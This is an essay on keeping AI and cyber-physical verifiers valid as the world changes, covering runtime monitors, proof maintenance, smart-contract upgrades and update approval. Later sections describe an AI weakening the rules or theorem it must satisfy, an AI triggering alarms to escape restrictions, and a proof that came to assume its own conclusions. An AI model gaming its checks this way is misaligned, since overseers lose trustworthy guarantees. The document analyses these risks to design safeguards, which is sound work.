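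If a model is widened far enough, it allows for some accident after every available action, including stopping. A verifier that requires a proof of safety must then refuse everything, which isn't safe in a moving car either. Long before that point, operators will be tempted to switch the verifier off. They can check for this problem in advance by counting how many actions in a log of good outcomes the verifier would have blocked using the wider model. If it would have blocked most of them, the model is too wide for the job, even if it is sound. This test can't establish that the remaining margin is large enough, because the log contains only conditions that have already occurred.

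### Specifications that barely age

A few tasks need no margin because their specifications contain almost no claims about the world. Checking a factorisation is one example, and proving that two programs are equivalent is a more useful one. If an AI rewrites a slow program to run faster, a verifier can require a proof that both versions return the same output for every input. That proof depends only on the meaning of the programming language and on hardware that executes it faithfully, so other changes in the world, such as changes in prices, can't undermine it.

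Even these assumptions can matter, as they did for the eBPF verifier. Two programs may return identical outputs while one of them leaks a password through its timing, and a verifier whose definition of equivalence covers only outputs would let the leaking program replace the other. A new version of the language may also change what an old instruction means, though such changes are rare and the language's developers usually announce them.

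The requirement can still change. If tax law changes, an AI's faster version of a tax program will still match the original, but both will calculate the wrong tax. Equivalence guarantees that the replacement adds no new errors, but the company still has to keep the original up to date. This guarantee is enough for many jobs people already give to AI, such as translating old code into a newer language, speeding up a calculation or simplifying a chip design. It isn't enough for an AI that books hotels or drives among people, because its specification has to mention the things that change.

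## Can a verifier detect that its model no longer fits the world?

A proof checker can't detect a new floor, but the system around it may if it includes a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the world model while the system runs. How much this helps depends on which assumptions the monitor checks and whether a safe action remains when one fails.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

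*Simplex*, a control design from the 1990s, pairs a capable but unverified main controller with a fallback controller that engineers have proved safe. A small decision module chooses between them. Because a moving machine has momentum, the module has to switch before the machine reaches an unsafe state, while the fallback can still prevent harm.

For the warehouse robot, the fallback is to brake to a stop. Suppose the module checks 20 times a second. At 2 m/s the robot covers 0.1 m between checks and then needs 1.4 m to stop, so the module lets the AI keep driving only if

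gap ≥ 0.1 + 1.4 = 1.5 m

On the old floor the robot always stops in time, whatever the AI commands. On the smooth floor the module switches at the same point, but the robot needs 2.4 m to stop. The switching condition tests the robot's position and speed but not the braking figure, so in this form Simplex protects against a bad controller but not a stale model.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends the idea to systems built from many parts. It derives a switching rule for each part from that part's assumptions about its surroundings.

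It is hard to prove in advance that a complicated machine's fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need this proof, so both the main controller and the fallback are unverified. At each step, the fallback proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's chosen command and should end in something the system can safely do forever, such as standing still. The decision module computes where the sequence would lead. If every outcome the model allows is safe, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it continues the sequence it stored earlier. The system starts with a safe stored sequence, and the module replaces it only with other safe sequences, so the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose.

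Mehmood and colleagues tried this on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With the networks alone, two of three aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

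The half-foot margin is very thin and depends on the aircraft flying as the module's model predicts. If they turned slightly more slowly, they could break the 1,500-foot rule, though they would still be far outside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that checking an uncertain system this way requires an accurate model, but they don't consider that too burdensome because traditional control theory requires one as well. That is a fair defense when comparing the approach with rival methods, but it doesn't give the verifier a way to detect the smooth floor.

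### Monitors derived from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the premise that any model of a physical system deviates from the real world. Its method derives two checks from a model already proved safe. The *controller monitor* tests whether the proof covers an action before the action takes effect. The *model monitor* tests whether the model could have led from one observation to the next. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors differ from those of Simplex in that they come with a proof of their own correctness and check the whole model, not just the controller.

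The model monitor would detect the smooth floor almost at once. After 0.05 seconds of braking, the robot's speed should have fallen by at least 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s, from 2 m/s to 1.9 or less. It has fallen only to 1.95, so the monitor raises an alarm. But by then the robot is about a metre from the shelf and already braking as hard as it can, so it hits the shelf at 1.4 m/s.

Two theorems in Mitsch and Platzer (2018), *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, show why the alarm doesn't help. If the controller chose a bad command, a fallback can replace it before it takes effect, and the safety proof still applies. If the physical world has departed from the model, the fallback restores safety only if it takes over where the departure began and the world follows the model from then on. The robot meets neither condition, because it has already braked and the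 floor is still smooth.

The monitor strengthens the guarantee by testing some of the conditions it depends on. This also answers critics who say that a real guarantee would need no monitor. If the robot started in a state that the proof covers and has passed every check since, Mitsch and Platzer's theorems establish that it is safe now. The theorems don't assume that the floor has behaved as modelled, because the monitor has checked that from measurements, but they do assume that the sensors are accurate to within a stated error. Only the prediction that the robot can still stop depends on what the floor does next.

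A passed check can also give very little evidence that the model still fits the world. While the robot moves at a steady speed, the checks pass on any floor, because they test the claim about braking only when the robot brakes.

Sensor error makes slow changes harder to detect. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft is supposed to fly at a constant speed, and each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 units. Two successive readings can then differ by 0.2 even if the speed hasn't changed, so a monitor that compares only successive readings must accept differences of that size. The true speed can therefore drift a little between readings, and eventually change a lot, without triggering an alarm.

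They solve this by keeping a running range of the speeds that fit all the readings so far. Suppose the readings are 0.50, 0.58 and 0.72. The first puts the speed between 0.40 and 0.60, and the second narrows this to between 0.48 and 0.60. The third puts it at 0.62 or higher, so no constant speed fits all three. Comparing only neighbouring readings would have raised no alarm, because they differ by just 0.08 and 0.14.

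In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, 6 per cent of the steps that the monitor passed in a water-tank system did not fit the model, and it raised false alarms on 7 per cent of the steps that did. A train controller's monitor did better, with no steps wrongly passed and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

### How long does detection take?

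The running range works if the sensor's error has a firm limit. Many errors don't, and then a single bad reading proves nothing.

Suppose the robot's brakes decelerate it at 2 m/s² on average, and the measurement from each braking has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 m/s². The monitor can use a standard statistical method, the cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running score. After each braking, the monitor calculates how many times more likely the reading is if the brakes have weakened than if they haven't, and adds the natural logarithm of that number to the score. The score never drops below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A threshold of roughly ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 gives about one false alarm per million brakings.

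If the brakes lose d m/s², the score rises on average by d² / (2 × 0.4²) per braking. This is the information that each sample contributes, so

brakings until the alarm ≈ 13.8 / (d² / 0.32)

The last column of the table gives the robot's collision speed if it is travelling at 2 m/s and starts braking 1.4 m from the shelf, the latest point the old model permits.

| Loss of braking (m/s²) | Information per braking | Brakings until the alarm | Speed at the shelf (m/s) |
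|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 110 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 18 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 5 | 1.4 |

Small losses take long to detect but cause gentler collisions. If one braking in 50 is as late as the model permits, the robot would bump into about two shelves before the monitor detected a loss of 0.2. With a loss of 1.0, it would have roughly a one in ten chance of a hard collision before the alarm. An AI optimised to save time will brake late much more often, which makes these figures worse. (The first bump would also serve as an alarm.)

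According to the formula, halving the measurement error cuts the delay from 110 brakings to 28, while accepting a thousand times as many false alarms only cuts it to 55. A company with 1,000 robots on one floor could pool their readings and collect 110 before most of the robots had braked once. Real delays would be somewhat longer than these figures, because the calculation assumes independent readings and a test tuned to the loss that actually occurs.

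A margin in the model gives the monitor time to detect a change. If the brakes deliver 2.5 m/s² but the proof assumes only 2, the monitor can look for a fall from 2.5. If wear reduces braking by 0.2 m/s², the monitor raises an alarm after about 110 brakings, while the proof's assumption is still true.

### Choosing which assumptions to watch

*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) requires a monitored assumption to fail well before the specification does, so that the system has time to react. A program must also be able to check the assumption quickly. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) had introduced the approach, which is meant for settings such as city streets, where nobody can list everything that might matter. Engineers analyse the car and its sensors to work out what the surroundings must not do, rather than modelling the whole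 street.

In Seshia's example, a self-driving car travels at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars, any of which might pull out. It needs 40 m to stop, and only two of the cars are within that distance. Seshia derives a sideways speed limit for each, 1 m/s for the first and 0.5 m/s for the second. The self-driving car checks these limits every few milliseconds with a laser sensor. If a car exceeds its limit, the self-driving car must take mitigating action, such as changing to a mode that guarantees a weaker specification.

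The example also shows how an error can enter the list of assumptions. Seshia allows 2 seconds for the stop, but a car that brakes steadily from 20 m/s over 40 m takes 4 seconds, so the sideways limits are probably too generous. The stopping distance ranges from 24 to 48 m depending on the road surface, and the analysis uses 40 m. On the worst surface the car needs 8 m more than that, and the monitor tracks the other cars, not the road. The method extracts assumptions about the car's surroundings but takes the description of the car as given.

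In simple cases a program can find the assumptions. It maps every way the surroundings could force a failure, then looks for the least burdensome set of moves that, if ruled out, would make failure impossible. It considers only moves at least T steps before a failure, which guarantees T steps of warning. For three cars on a small grid, the program found three moves to watch for, each giving one step of warning. Seshia says this approach is hard to scale up and its sensor model is highly simplified.

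### Acting when no verified model fits

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) restricts a learning agent to actions that the proof covers for as long as the model monitor finds no mismatch between the model and the world. When the monitor detects a mismatch, the agent may choose any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to think that the approved actions are safer than the others.

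Fulton and Platzer tested this with a simulated car that follows another. When the simulation matched the model, their trained agent crashed from none of about 12,850 starting positions, while an ordinary learning agent crashed from more than 10,000. They then gave each step a 5 per cent chance of a sudden change in the distance between the cars that the model did not include. After 100,000 training steps, their agent crashed from 5 starting positions and the ordinary agent from 10,561.

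But when started from 96 per cent of the positions, their agent braked so much that it lost the car in front. It kept a steady distance when started from only 484 positions, though this was still better than the ordinary agent's 45. Much of its safety came from hanging back, which is a drawback in traffic or a warehouse. At the highest level of disturbance tested, the agent crashed from 41 starting positions. That fell to 34 when it was also rewarded for returning to behaviour consistent with the model.

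A rule that lifts all restrictions on a powerful AI after an alarm would be dangerous, because an AI that could achieve more without the restrictions would have a reason to trigger alarms.

Their later method, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), is more cautious. The agent starts with several models, each with its own safety proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. When an observation contradicts a model, the agent discards that model, which can give it more actions to choose from. Over 1,000 training episodes of a similar driving task, this agent had no crashes, compared with 204 for the 2018 method. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe if one of the initial models is accurate.

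This deals well with uncertainty about a world that stays the same, but less well with change. Suppose the robot has two models, one with braking of exactly 2 m/s² and one with exactly 1. It begins with the long gaps that the second model requires. The first time it brakes on the old floor, it rules out the second model and speeds up. The first time it brakes after the company lays the smooth floor, it rules out the first model too and has no model left, even though the second model, which it discarded, now fits. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since neither model was accurate throughout.

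Restoring the discarded models at suitable moments would help. Fulton and Platzer do this when their simulated car finishes one part of a journey, such as crossing a junction, and begins another. They also describe an agent that prefers safe actions whose results will distinguish between the models. A warehouse robot could combine the two ideas by returning to its long gaps each morning and testing its brakes in an empty aisle. It would then discover an overnight change to the floor before it came near a shelf.

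### Knowledge that expires

More recent work also lets the model change during use. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, developed a *shield*, a program that overrides unsafe commands, and let it become less strict as it learns. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is

a = θu + φ

where u is the acceleration that the controller commands, and θ and φ are unknown constants. The safety proof uses only upper and lower bounds on these constants. The train starts with cautious bounds and tightens them as noisy measurements arrive. Each new bound has a small chance of being wrong, and all these chances together must stay within a fixed budget, such as one in a million.

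Suppose 100 readings of the robot's braking average 2.5 m/s², again with an error of 0.4 each. If the shield uses its whole budget on one estimate, it must allow for an error of 4.75 × 0.4 / √100 = 0.19 m/s², so it may assume braking of at least 2.31. After a single reading of 2.5, it could have assumed only 0.6. The AI may decide how to weight the readings, but it must do so without knowing their values. Otherwise it could take several readings and keep the most favourable.

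In this scheme the bounds on θ and φ never loosen. Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge never cause a state classified as safe to be reclassified as unsafe, which is reasonable if the parameters are constant. But if the robot's brakes wear down to 2.0, the shield will be stale because it will keep using the 2.31 it learned earlier.

In another example, Feng and colleagues assume a limit on how quickly the effect of the track's slope can change per metre. The shield loosens the bound as the train moves away from where it took a measurement. A shield could treat time in the same way. If the brakes lose at most 0.01 m/s² a day, a bound of 2.31 m/s² would fall to 2.01 m/s² after 30 days without new measurements. This remedy requires a trustworthy limit on the rate of change, which doesn't exist for a floor that somebody replaces overnight.

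Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that verification continuously compare a learned world model with the real environment. For a warehouse delivery robot, if traffic patterns shift and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier would reject risky changes to the robot's behaviour. It would also mark a tempting but rarely used shortcut as uncertified, since forklifts might cross it. Delgrange offers this as a research agenda and notes that current estimates of a learned model's error often assume that the data distribution stays the same, which is false when the world changes.

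Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that a system that detects a change must also work out what the change means for safe operation. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility but not how to drive when visibility drops.

### Why an alarm may not help

A fallback can depend on the same assumption as the controller it replaces, as Ariane 5's backup navigation unit did. The robot has this problem because its fallback is to brake, and its braking has weakened.

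The company could design the fallback for braking of only 1 m/s², but the verifier would then have to enforce the longer gaps all the time, which is the same as adopting the wider model from the start. A monitor can therefore replace a safety margin only for changes that become visible before they do harm, such as gradual wear or a new floor that the robot first tests in an empty aisle. Software agents are often in a better position because they can stop acting, as the travel agent can stop booking. But stopping doesn't recover money already spent, and the cloud jobs run up costs while they shut down.

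The monitor's sensors miss some changes. A monitor that read only the travel agency's ledger might never have raised an alarm about the provider's fee. But a change that the sensors don't measure can still affect what they do measure. When a mechanic fits wheels that are 10 per cent larger, the robot underestimates its speed, and a true braking rate of 2 m/s² appears as 1.82. The cumulative-sum test would detect this after about 130 brakings, though its alarm would indicate a change in the brakes instead of the wheels.

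Even rare false alarms are a practical threat. If 1,000 robots each brake 1,000 times a day, one false alarm per million brakings means one a day. If the floor really changes once a year, staff will see several hundred false alarms for each true one and be tempted to ignore the monitor or switch it off. The designers of TCAS had a similar worry when they restricted how often it could reverse its advice. A stricter threshold, with one false alarm per billion brakings, would reduce false alarms to about one every three years, while the delay in detecting a loss of 0.2 m/s² would grow only from 110 brakings to about 165.

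Better sensors or statistics will not detect a change in what people want, such as the company's new half-metre rule. A person who knows about both the rule and the verifier has to give the warning.

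## Can a verifier be updated without losing its guarantee?

Updating a stale verifier involves three jobs: changing the model or the specification, proving whatever the change requires, and deciding whether the new version should take over. For the warehouse's smooth floor, an engineer lowers the braking figure from 2 to 1 m/s². The stopping-distance formula holds for any braking figure, so the engineer doesn't have to prove anything new. The company then decides whether the robots run on the new number. These jobs are easy to confuse because one person or one AI can do all three in an afternoon, but a proof checker checks only the proof.

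### Changing the rules after a surprise

Some controllers are written by a program instead of a person. An engineer writes down assumptions about the environment and guarantees for the system, and the program builds a controller that keeps the guarantees as long as the assumptions hold. If these rules can take any form, this can take too long to be practical, so engineers often use a limited class called *GR(1)*. Its rules describe how things start, what must hold at every step, and what must happen again and again. A set of rules is *realisable* if some controller can satisfy it.

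Once the environment breaks an assumption, such a controller may do anything at all without violating its specification. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, present a method for revising the rules after this happens. It starts from the old assumptions A, the old guarantees G and a recording of the surprise, and searches for new rules A′ and G′ such that:

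- A′ allows the recorded event and everything that A allowed
- G′ is the same as G or weaker
- A′ and G′ together are realisable

In the main example, two devices share a bus, which is a channel on a chip, and an arbiter controls which of them may use it. The arbiter guarantees that each device eventually gets access after requesting it, that the two never have access together, and that neither has access while the bus is locked. The only assumption is that the bus is never locked, but in the example it later locks.

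Deleting the assumption would make the guarantees impossible, because an arbiter can't serve anyone on a bus that stays locked forever. An earlier method by Buckworth and colleagues therefore also deleted the rule against access during a lock. Georgescu and colleagues weaken the assumption instead. If a means "the bus is unlocked", □ means "at every step" and ◇ means "now or later", the change is

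□a becomes □◇a

The bus can now be locked at times, as long as it always becomes unlocked again. The arbiter can wait for each lock to end, so it keeps all its guarantees.

Where several revisions would work, the method prefers the one with the strongest assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues argue against weakening the assumptions more than a single event requires, because if a later surprise forces them to be weakened again, there may be no controller that can meet every guarantee, and one would have to be dropped. But the preference also ties the new model closely to the one recorded event. The arbiter's revised rules also assume that the bus locks only while neither device is requesting or using it. That was true in the recorded event, but nobody has shown that it is true in general. If the bus locks during a request, the rules will have to be revised again.

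A mine pump shows what happens when the guarantees conflict. The controller must run the pump when the water is high and stop it when there is methane, because the pump could set off an explosion. The engineers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no controller can obey both rules. Deleting the methane rule produces a controller that always runs the pump, and deleting the water rule produces one that never runs it. It is better to weaken the water rule to "run the pump when the water is high and there is no methane". Logic alone can't determine which rule to weaken, so someone who knows that methane explodes has to choose.

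The paper reports that its program kept every guarantee in all five case studies. The printed rules for the mine don't support this, since they let the pump run at the next step if methane and high water are both still present. The rules also assume that methane and high water never occur together while the pump is running. That assumption fits the recorded event, in which the pump was off, but running a pump doesn't keep methane out of a mine. The assumption is there because it makes the rules realisable. Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, rather than because they describe the environment.

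The program examined 4,571 candidate specifications for the mine pump. Georgescu and colleagues consider the method too slow for a running system and suggest preparing revisions in advance for foreseeable failures.

### Proving the new version

The large proof that has been kept up to date the longest is for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, estimates that designing, documenting, writing and verifying the first version took about 25 person-years, and that a repeat would take fewer than 10. According to the slides *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, the project started with 200,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of C. By 2022, the proofs had passed a million lines (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*), because the kernel ran on more kinds of processor and the team had proved more about it.

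The team has revised the proofs continually since 2009, mostly to add features or make the kernel faster. The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much work it takes to verify. In their 2009 paper on the kernel, the developers described a feature that changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify because it affected so many other parts.

Much of this work is repairing old proofs. A proof refers to definitions by their names and exact form, so editing a definition can break the proof even if the conclusion is still true. Repair tools try to reuse the old argument. For example, when a programmer replaces a data structure with an equivalent one, Pumpkin Pi uses the translation between the two to rewrite the old proofs for the new structure. If the edit has made the conclusion false, no tool can repair the proof, and the failure is a useful warning.

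AI provers made rapid progress on this kind of work in 2026. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reported a small model that proved 51.67 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06 per cent in earlier attempts. Another system, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, proved up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a seL4 benchmark. By October, Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to the company's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The technology writer Tom Smith puts the total length at 180 million lines in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

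Most of these proofs were new rather than repairs of old ones. But if an AI can write a proof from scratch in a few days, it matters much less whether an old proof still holds after an edit. An organisation with such a prover can no longer cite the effort of proof as a reason to leave a verifier out of date.

### What people still have to read

Many researchers conclude that people should now spend their time reviewing specifications and assumptions, since machines can handle the proofs. The strongest support comes from Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents to prove security properties of the main software library of Signal, the messaging app, down to the instructions that the processor runs. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people have to trust only the roughly 26,000 lines that state the properties and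 describe the processor. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read those in 130 hours, while reading the proofs would take about 16 working years.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their figures come from other people's studies. In one benchmark, almost all AI-written models of real systems were correctly formed, but only about 46 per cent of what they described conformed to the actual code. In another, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 per cent of all its statements had the intended meaning. In a third, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

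In one of their examples, a single wrong detail made a false claim provable. Somebody asked an AI system to formalise the claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The system's version was correct except that it made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the "if" part is never true and the whole statement counts as true.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the October proofs. They cover 239 entry points to the 123 libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux. They rule out crashes and memory errors but don't establish that a library returns the right answer.

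So the claim is largely correct, but it assumes a proof checker without bugs like the 13 that Cai and colleagues found in the eBPF scheme. Also, 26,000 lines is a lot to reread after every change, about three times the length of seL4's original C code. And reading can reveal only a mismatch between the text and what people meant. A reviewer who reads "at least 2 m/s²" in the warehouse's world model can't tell from it that the floor is new.

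People also don't reliably go back to a specification once the work is finished. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the specifications that programmers now write for AI coding agents, using 21 interviews and 266 active software projects. These specifications are in ordinary language and have no proofs attached. The study found that more detailed specifications were more prone to decay. People described comparing the specification with the code mainly when they completed a change, not over time. A formal specification has an advantage here because a change to the code can break a proof and so attract attention, but a change in the world doesn't break any proofs.

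### How a proof came to prove less

An update can go wrong even when nothing in the world has changed and every check succeeds. Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, found this in their own work on a pair of water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one. A controller reads the levels at regular intervals and sets the pump. The researchers wanted to prove four things in the proof system Isabelle:

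- *safety*: neither tank overflows
- *settling*: after a new target, the lower level comes close to it within a limited time
- *tracking*: it stays there as long as the target does
- *availability*: the system behaves acceptably for enough of the time

The work began with nine files that contained the definitions and theorems but left ten proofs unfinished. ChatGPT suggested proofs, Isabelle checked them, and a developer chose which versions to keep. Of the 59 versions in the archive, 36 failed. The work grew to 16 files with about 6,250 lines, and Isabelle accepted all of it, with no unfinished proofs and no added axioms.

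The researchers then compared the result with their starting point. Of the 100 original definitions and theorems, 84 kept the same content and 16 changed. Some changes were improvements. Four supplied or reworked meanings for terms the first version had left open, and four others made the physical argument sounder by restricting the cases it covered.

Six changes affected the safety limit. The original rule required each level to stay below the tank's capacity, and the new one also allowed it to equal the capacity:

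level < capacity became level ≤ capacity

The runtime monitor also used the new rule, so it reported a completely full tank as safe. If the tank holds 100 cm of water and the sensor reads 1 cm too low, the tank is already overflowing when the sensor reads 100, but the monitor still reports it as safe.

The remaining two changes did the most damage, because they affected the main result.

| | What the theorem assumed | What it concluded |
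|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Permitted settings; a genuine run of the controller | Safety, settling, tracking, availability |
| Later version | Permitted settings; settling, tracking, availability | Safety, settling, tracking, availability |

The later theorem is true, and Isabelle correctly accepted it, but for three of the four requirements the proof only has to repeat an assumption. The theorem kept its old name, double_tank_end_to_end_assurance, so an inspector who checked only that the files built, that no proof had a gap and that the expected theorem was there would have found no problem.

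The paper describes a long sequence of edits that each looked reasonable, and it doesn't suggest that ChatGPT or anyone else set out to cheat. When a proof fails because a fact is missing, adding that fact as an assumption lets the proof pass but removes the warning that the fact still needs to be proved.

To recover, Woodcock and colleagues used a tool called CAPRI, which adds a second test to Isabelle's. If R is the old collection of files, R′ is the proposed one and C is an *edit contract* that lists what may change, then

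accept R′ only if R′ builds and the differences between R and R′ conform to C

For an ordinary proof task, the contract freezes the theorem, its assumptions, the definitions and all other files, so only the proof text can change. When the researchers replaced a theorem with a trivial one in one trial, Isabelle accepted the files but CAPRI rejected them.

They then went back to the nine original files and completed all ten unfinished proofs by 31 July 2026. Whenever a definition had to change, they first wrote a wider contract that named the change. The rebuilt theorem still assumes that the controller's runs satisfy a list of conditions, including clauses on strict safety and on tracking. Nobody has yet proved that the actual runs do. The guarantee therefore still depends heavily on this assumption, which now has its own entry in the list of unfinished work.

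CAPRI compares text rather than meaning, so it can't detect a poor definition where the contract allows edits. The evidence comes from one small project. The researchers themselves decided which changes mattered, and only a co-author has repeated the checks. The case shows that a verified development can lose much of its content without any check failing, but not how often this happens.

### Code that nobody can change, and code that somebody can

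Ethereum, a public blockchain, has tried both fixed and changeable rules with large sums of money at stake. Its users publish programs called *smart contracts*, which hold and move funds. By default, nobody can alter a contract after it is published, not even its author, so people can read the code before trusting it with money and know that it won't change later.

A contract's surroundings may change even if its code does not. Every instruction on Ethereum has a price in units called *gas*, and a contract that runs out of gas fails. For years, contracts commonly paid each other using a method that gave the recipient only 2,300 gas, enough to record the payment but too little to do anything dangerous. Reading a stored value cost 200 gas. As Ethereum's database grew, reading from it took more work than that price reflected, so in December 2019 a change called EIP-1884 raised the price to 800.

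Suppose a contract reads two stored values whenever it receives money and then writes a log entry for 1,300 gas:

before: 2 × 200 + 1,300 = 1,700 gas

after: 2 × 800 + 1,300 = 2,900 gas

From then on, every payment by the old method fails. According to news reports before the change, it would break about 680 contracts on Aragon, a platform for running organisations. Any proof that such a contract always accepts payments would have gone stale that day, because it would have relied on the old price list.

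The owners couldn't repair the contracts, but Ethereum's developers could change the contracts' environment again. Since April 2021, the sender of a transaction has been able to pay for certain reads in advance, after which each read costs the contract only 100 gas. According to its proposal, this feature could free contracts stuck since EIP-1884. This worked because a few people control how much gas each operation costs, much as one operator controls the tunnel of line 14 in Paris.

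If code can't be changed, its mistakes are also permanent. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a shared piece of code that 587 wallets depended on. About 514,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, was locked inside them, and nobody could release it.

Many developers therefore make their contracts upgradeable. Users deal with a small fixed contract, the *proxy*, which passes each request to another contract that contains the rules. Whoever holds the upgrade key can point the proxy to a contract with different rules. A proof about the current rules then protects users only as long as the key holder is honest and careful and nobody steals the key.

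All three conditions have failed in practice or could have. In March 2021, somebody with a stolen key upgraded the contract of the company PAID Network, created more than 59 million of its tokens and sold some of them for about $3 million. Nomad, a service for moving funds between blockchains, was robbed without a stolen key. It was supposed to pay out only on messages whose proof matched an approved fingerprint. In June 2022, a routine upgrade added zero to the approved fingerprints. The contract also assigned zero to messages without any proof, so it now accepted all of them. Like the water-tank theorem, the check was still in place but no longer excluded what it was meant to exclude. In August, hundreds of people took about $190 million.

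The largest loss was at the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve each transfer from one of its main wallets. In February 2025, attackers tampered with the web page where the approvers viewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed replaced the wallet's rules. The attackers took about $1.5 billion. Having several approvers didn't help, because they all relied on the same page.

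These cases show that an upgrade key needs at least as much protection as the rules it can replace. They don't give a failure rate, because most upgrades go unnoticed.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, allows a middle ground between fixed rules and free upgrades. Makers of AI software that reads scans, for example, want to retrain it as new data arrive, but each significant change used to require a new application. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency the power to approve *predetermined change control plans*, which describe future changes in advance, and the agency finished its guidance on plans for AI software two years later.

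The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan must describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. It also specifies the test data, the scores a new version must reach and how that version will reach users. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that stays within it without further approval. The manufacturer may not release a version under the plan if it misses a required score, and significant changes outside the plan still need an application.

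A verifier could have such a plan too, if its proof covers a range of values, as the warehouse's does for the braking figure b. The company could approve a procedure once: each Monday, every robot makes 20 test stops in an empty aisle, and b becomes the lowest result minus the measurement error, but never more than 2 m/s². If b comes out below 0.5, the robots stay parked and somebody investigates. The company has then authorised a whole range of world models along with a way to choose between them. (The engineers of ACAS X do something similar when they recompute its table and keep the proofs.)

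Permitted changes can still add up, but the law on these plans includes a protection against this. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new one with the version the FDA originally reviewed, so one series of small permitted changes can't become the starting point for the next. The developers of the water tanks had no such rule until they went back to their first version.

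A plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw, and its tests can go out of date. If a manufacturer keeps using scans from 2024 to approve new versions, the scores will become less and less informative about the patients of 2030.

### Who should approve an update?

In 2026, AI systems can write the new rule, the new world model and the proof that make up an update. The AI that a verifier restrains may well be the best available author, since it knows which of its requests the verifier refused and why. But it would also benefit from a weaker rule, because more of its actions would pass. It could weaken the rule without any ill intent. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove, because that is often easier than proving the original.

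A sensible division of labour lets the AI write proofs freely, because a checker can test them, but leaves the final decision on rules and assumptions to someone else. DeepMind's agents worked roughly this way on Signal. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification. One lesson from the Bybit theft is that whoever approves an update also has to see the actual change on a display the AI can't influence, not a summary the AI wrote.

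In *independent review*, someone with no stake in approving the change examines it. This is the only safeguard discussed here that can catch a rule that is formally valid but wrong for its purpose, as in the pump and methane example. It is also slow, and reviewers get tired. If an AI proposes 50 updates a day, reviewers will soon approve them without reading them.

A mandatory delay before an update gives other people time to object, but it also delays repairs. In September 2021, a faulty upgrade to Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, began to hand out tokens to users who weren't entitled to them. About 280,000 tokens, worth more than $80 million, were at risk. Every change to Compound had to go through a process of about seven days, so its developers could see the error but had no quick way to stop it. A delay also doesn't help if nobody examines the proposal. In April 2022, an attacker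 made a malicious proposal to Beanstalk, another financial service, and waited the required day. The attacker then borrowed enough money for a few seconds to win the vote, and the service lost about $180 million.

*Expiry dates* address the opposite problem, a verifier that nobody updates. They help only where stopping is safe and renewal requires a new measurement.

A *proof that the new rule is no weaker than the old* can take much of the load off the reviewers. It needs two parts. The new world model must allow everything that the old one allowed, and whatever satisfies the new specification must also satisfy the old one. In symbols, with W and S for the old versions and W′ and S′ for the new:

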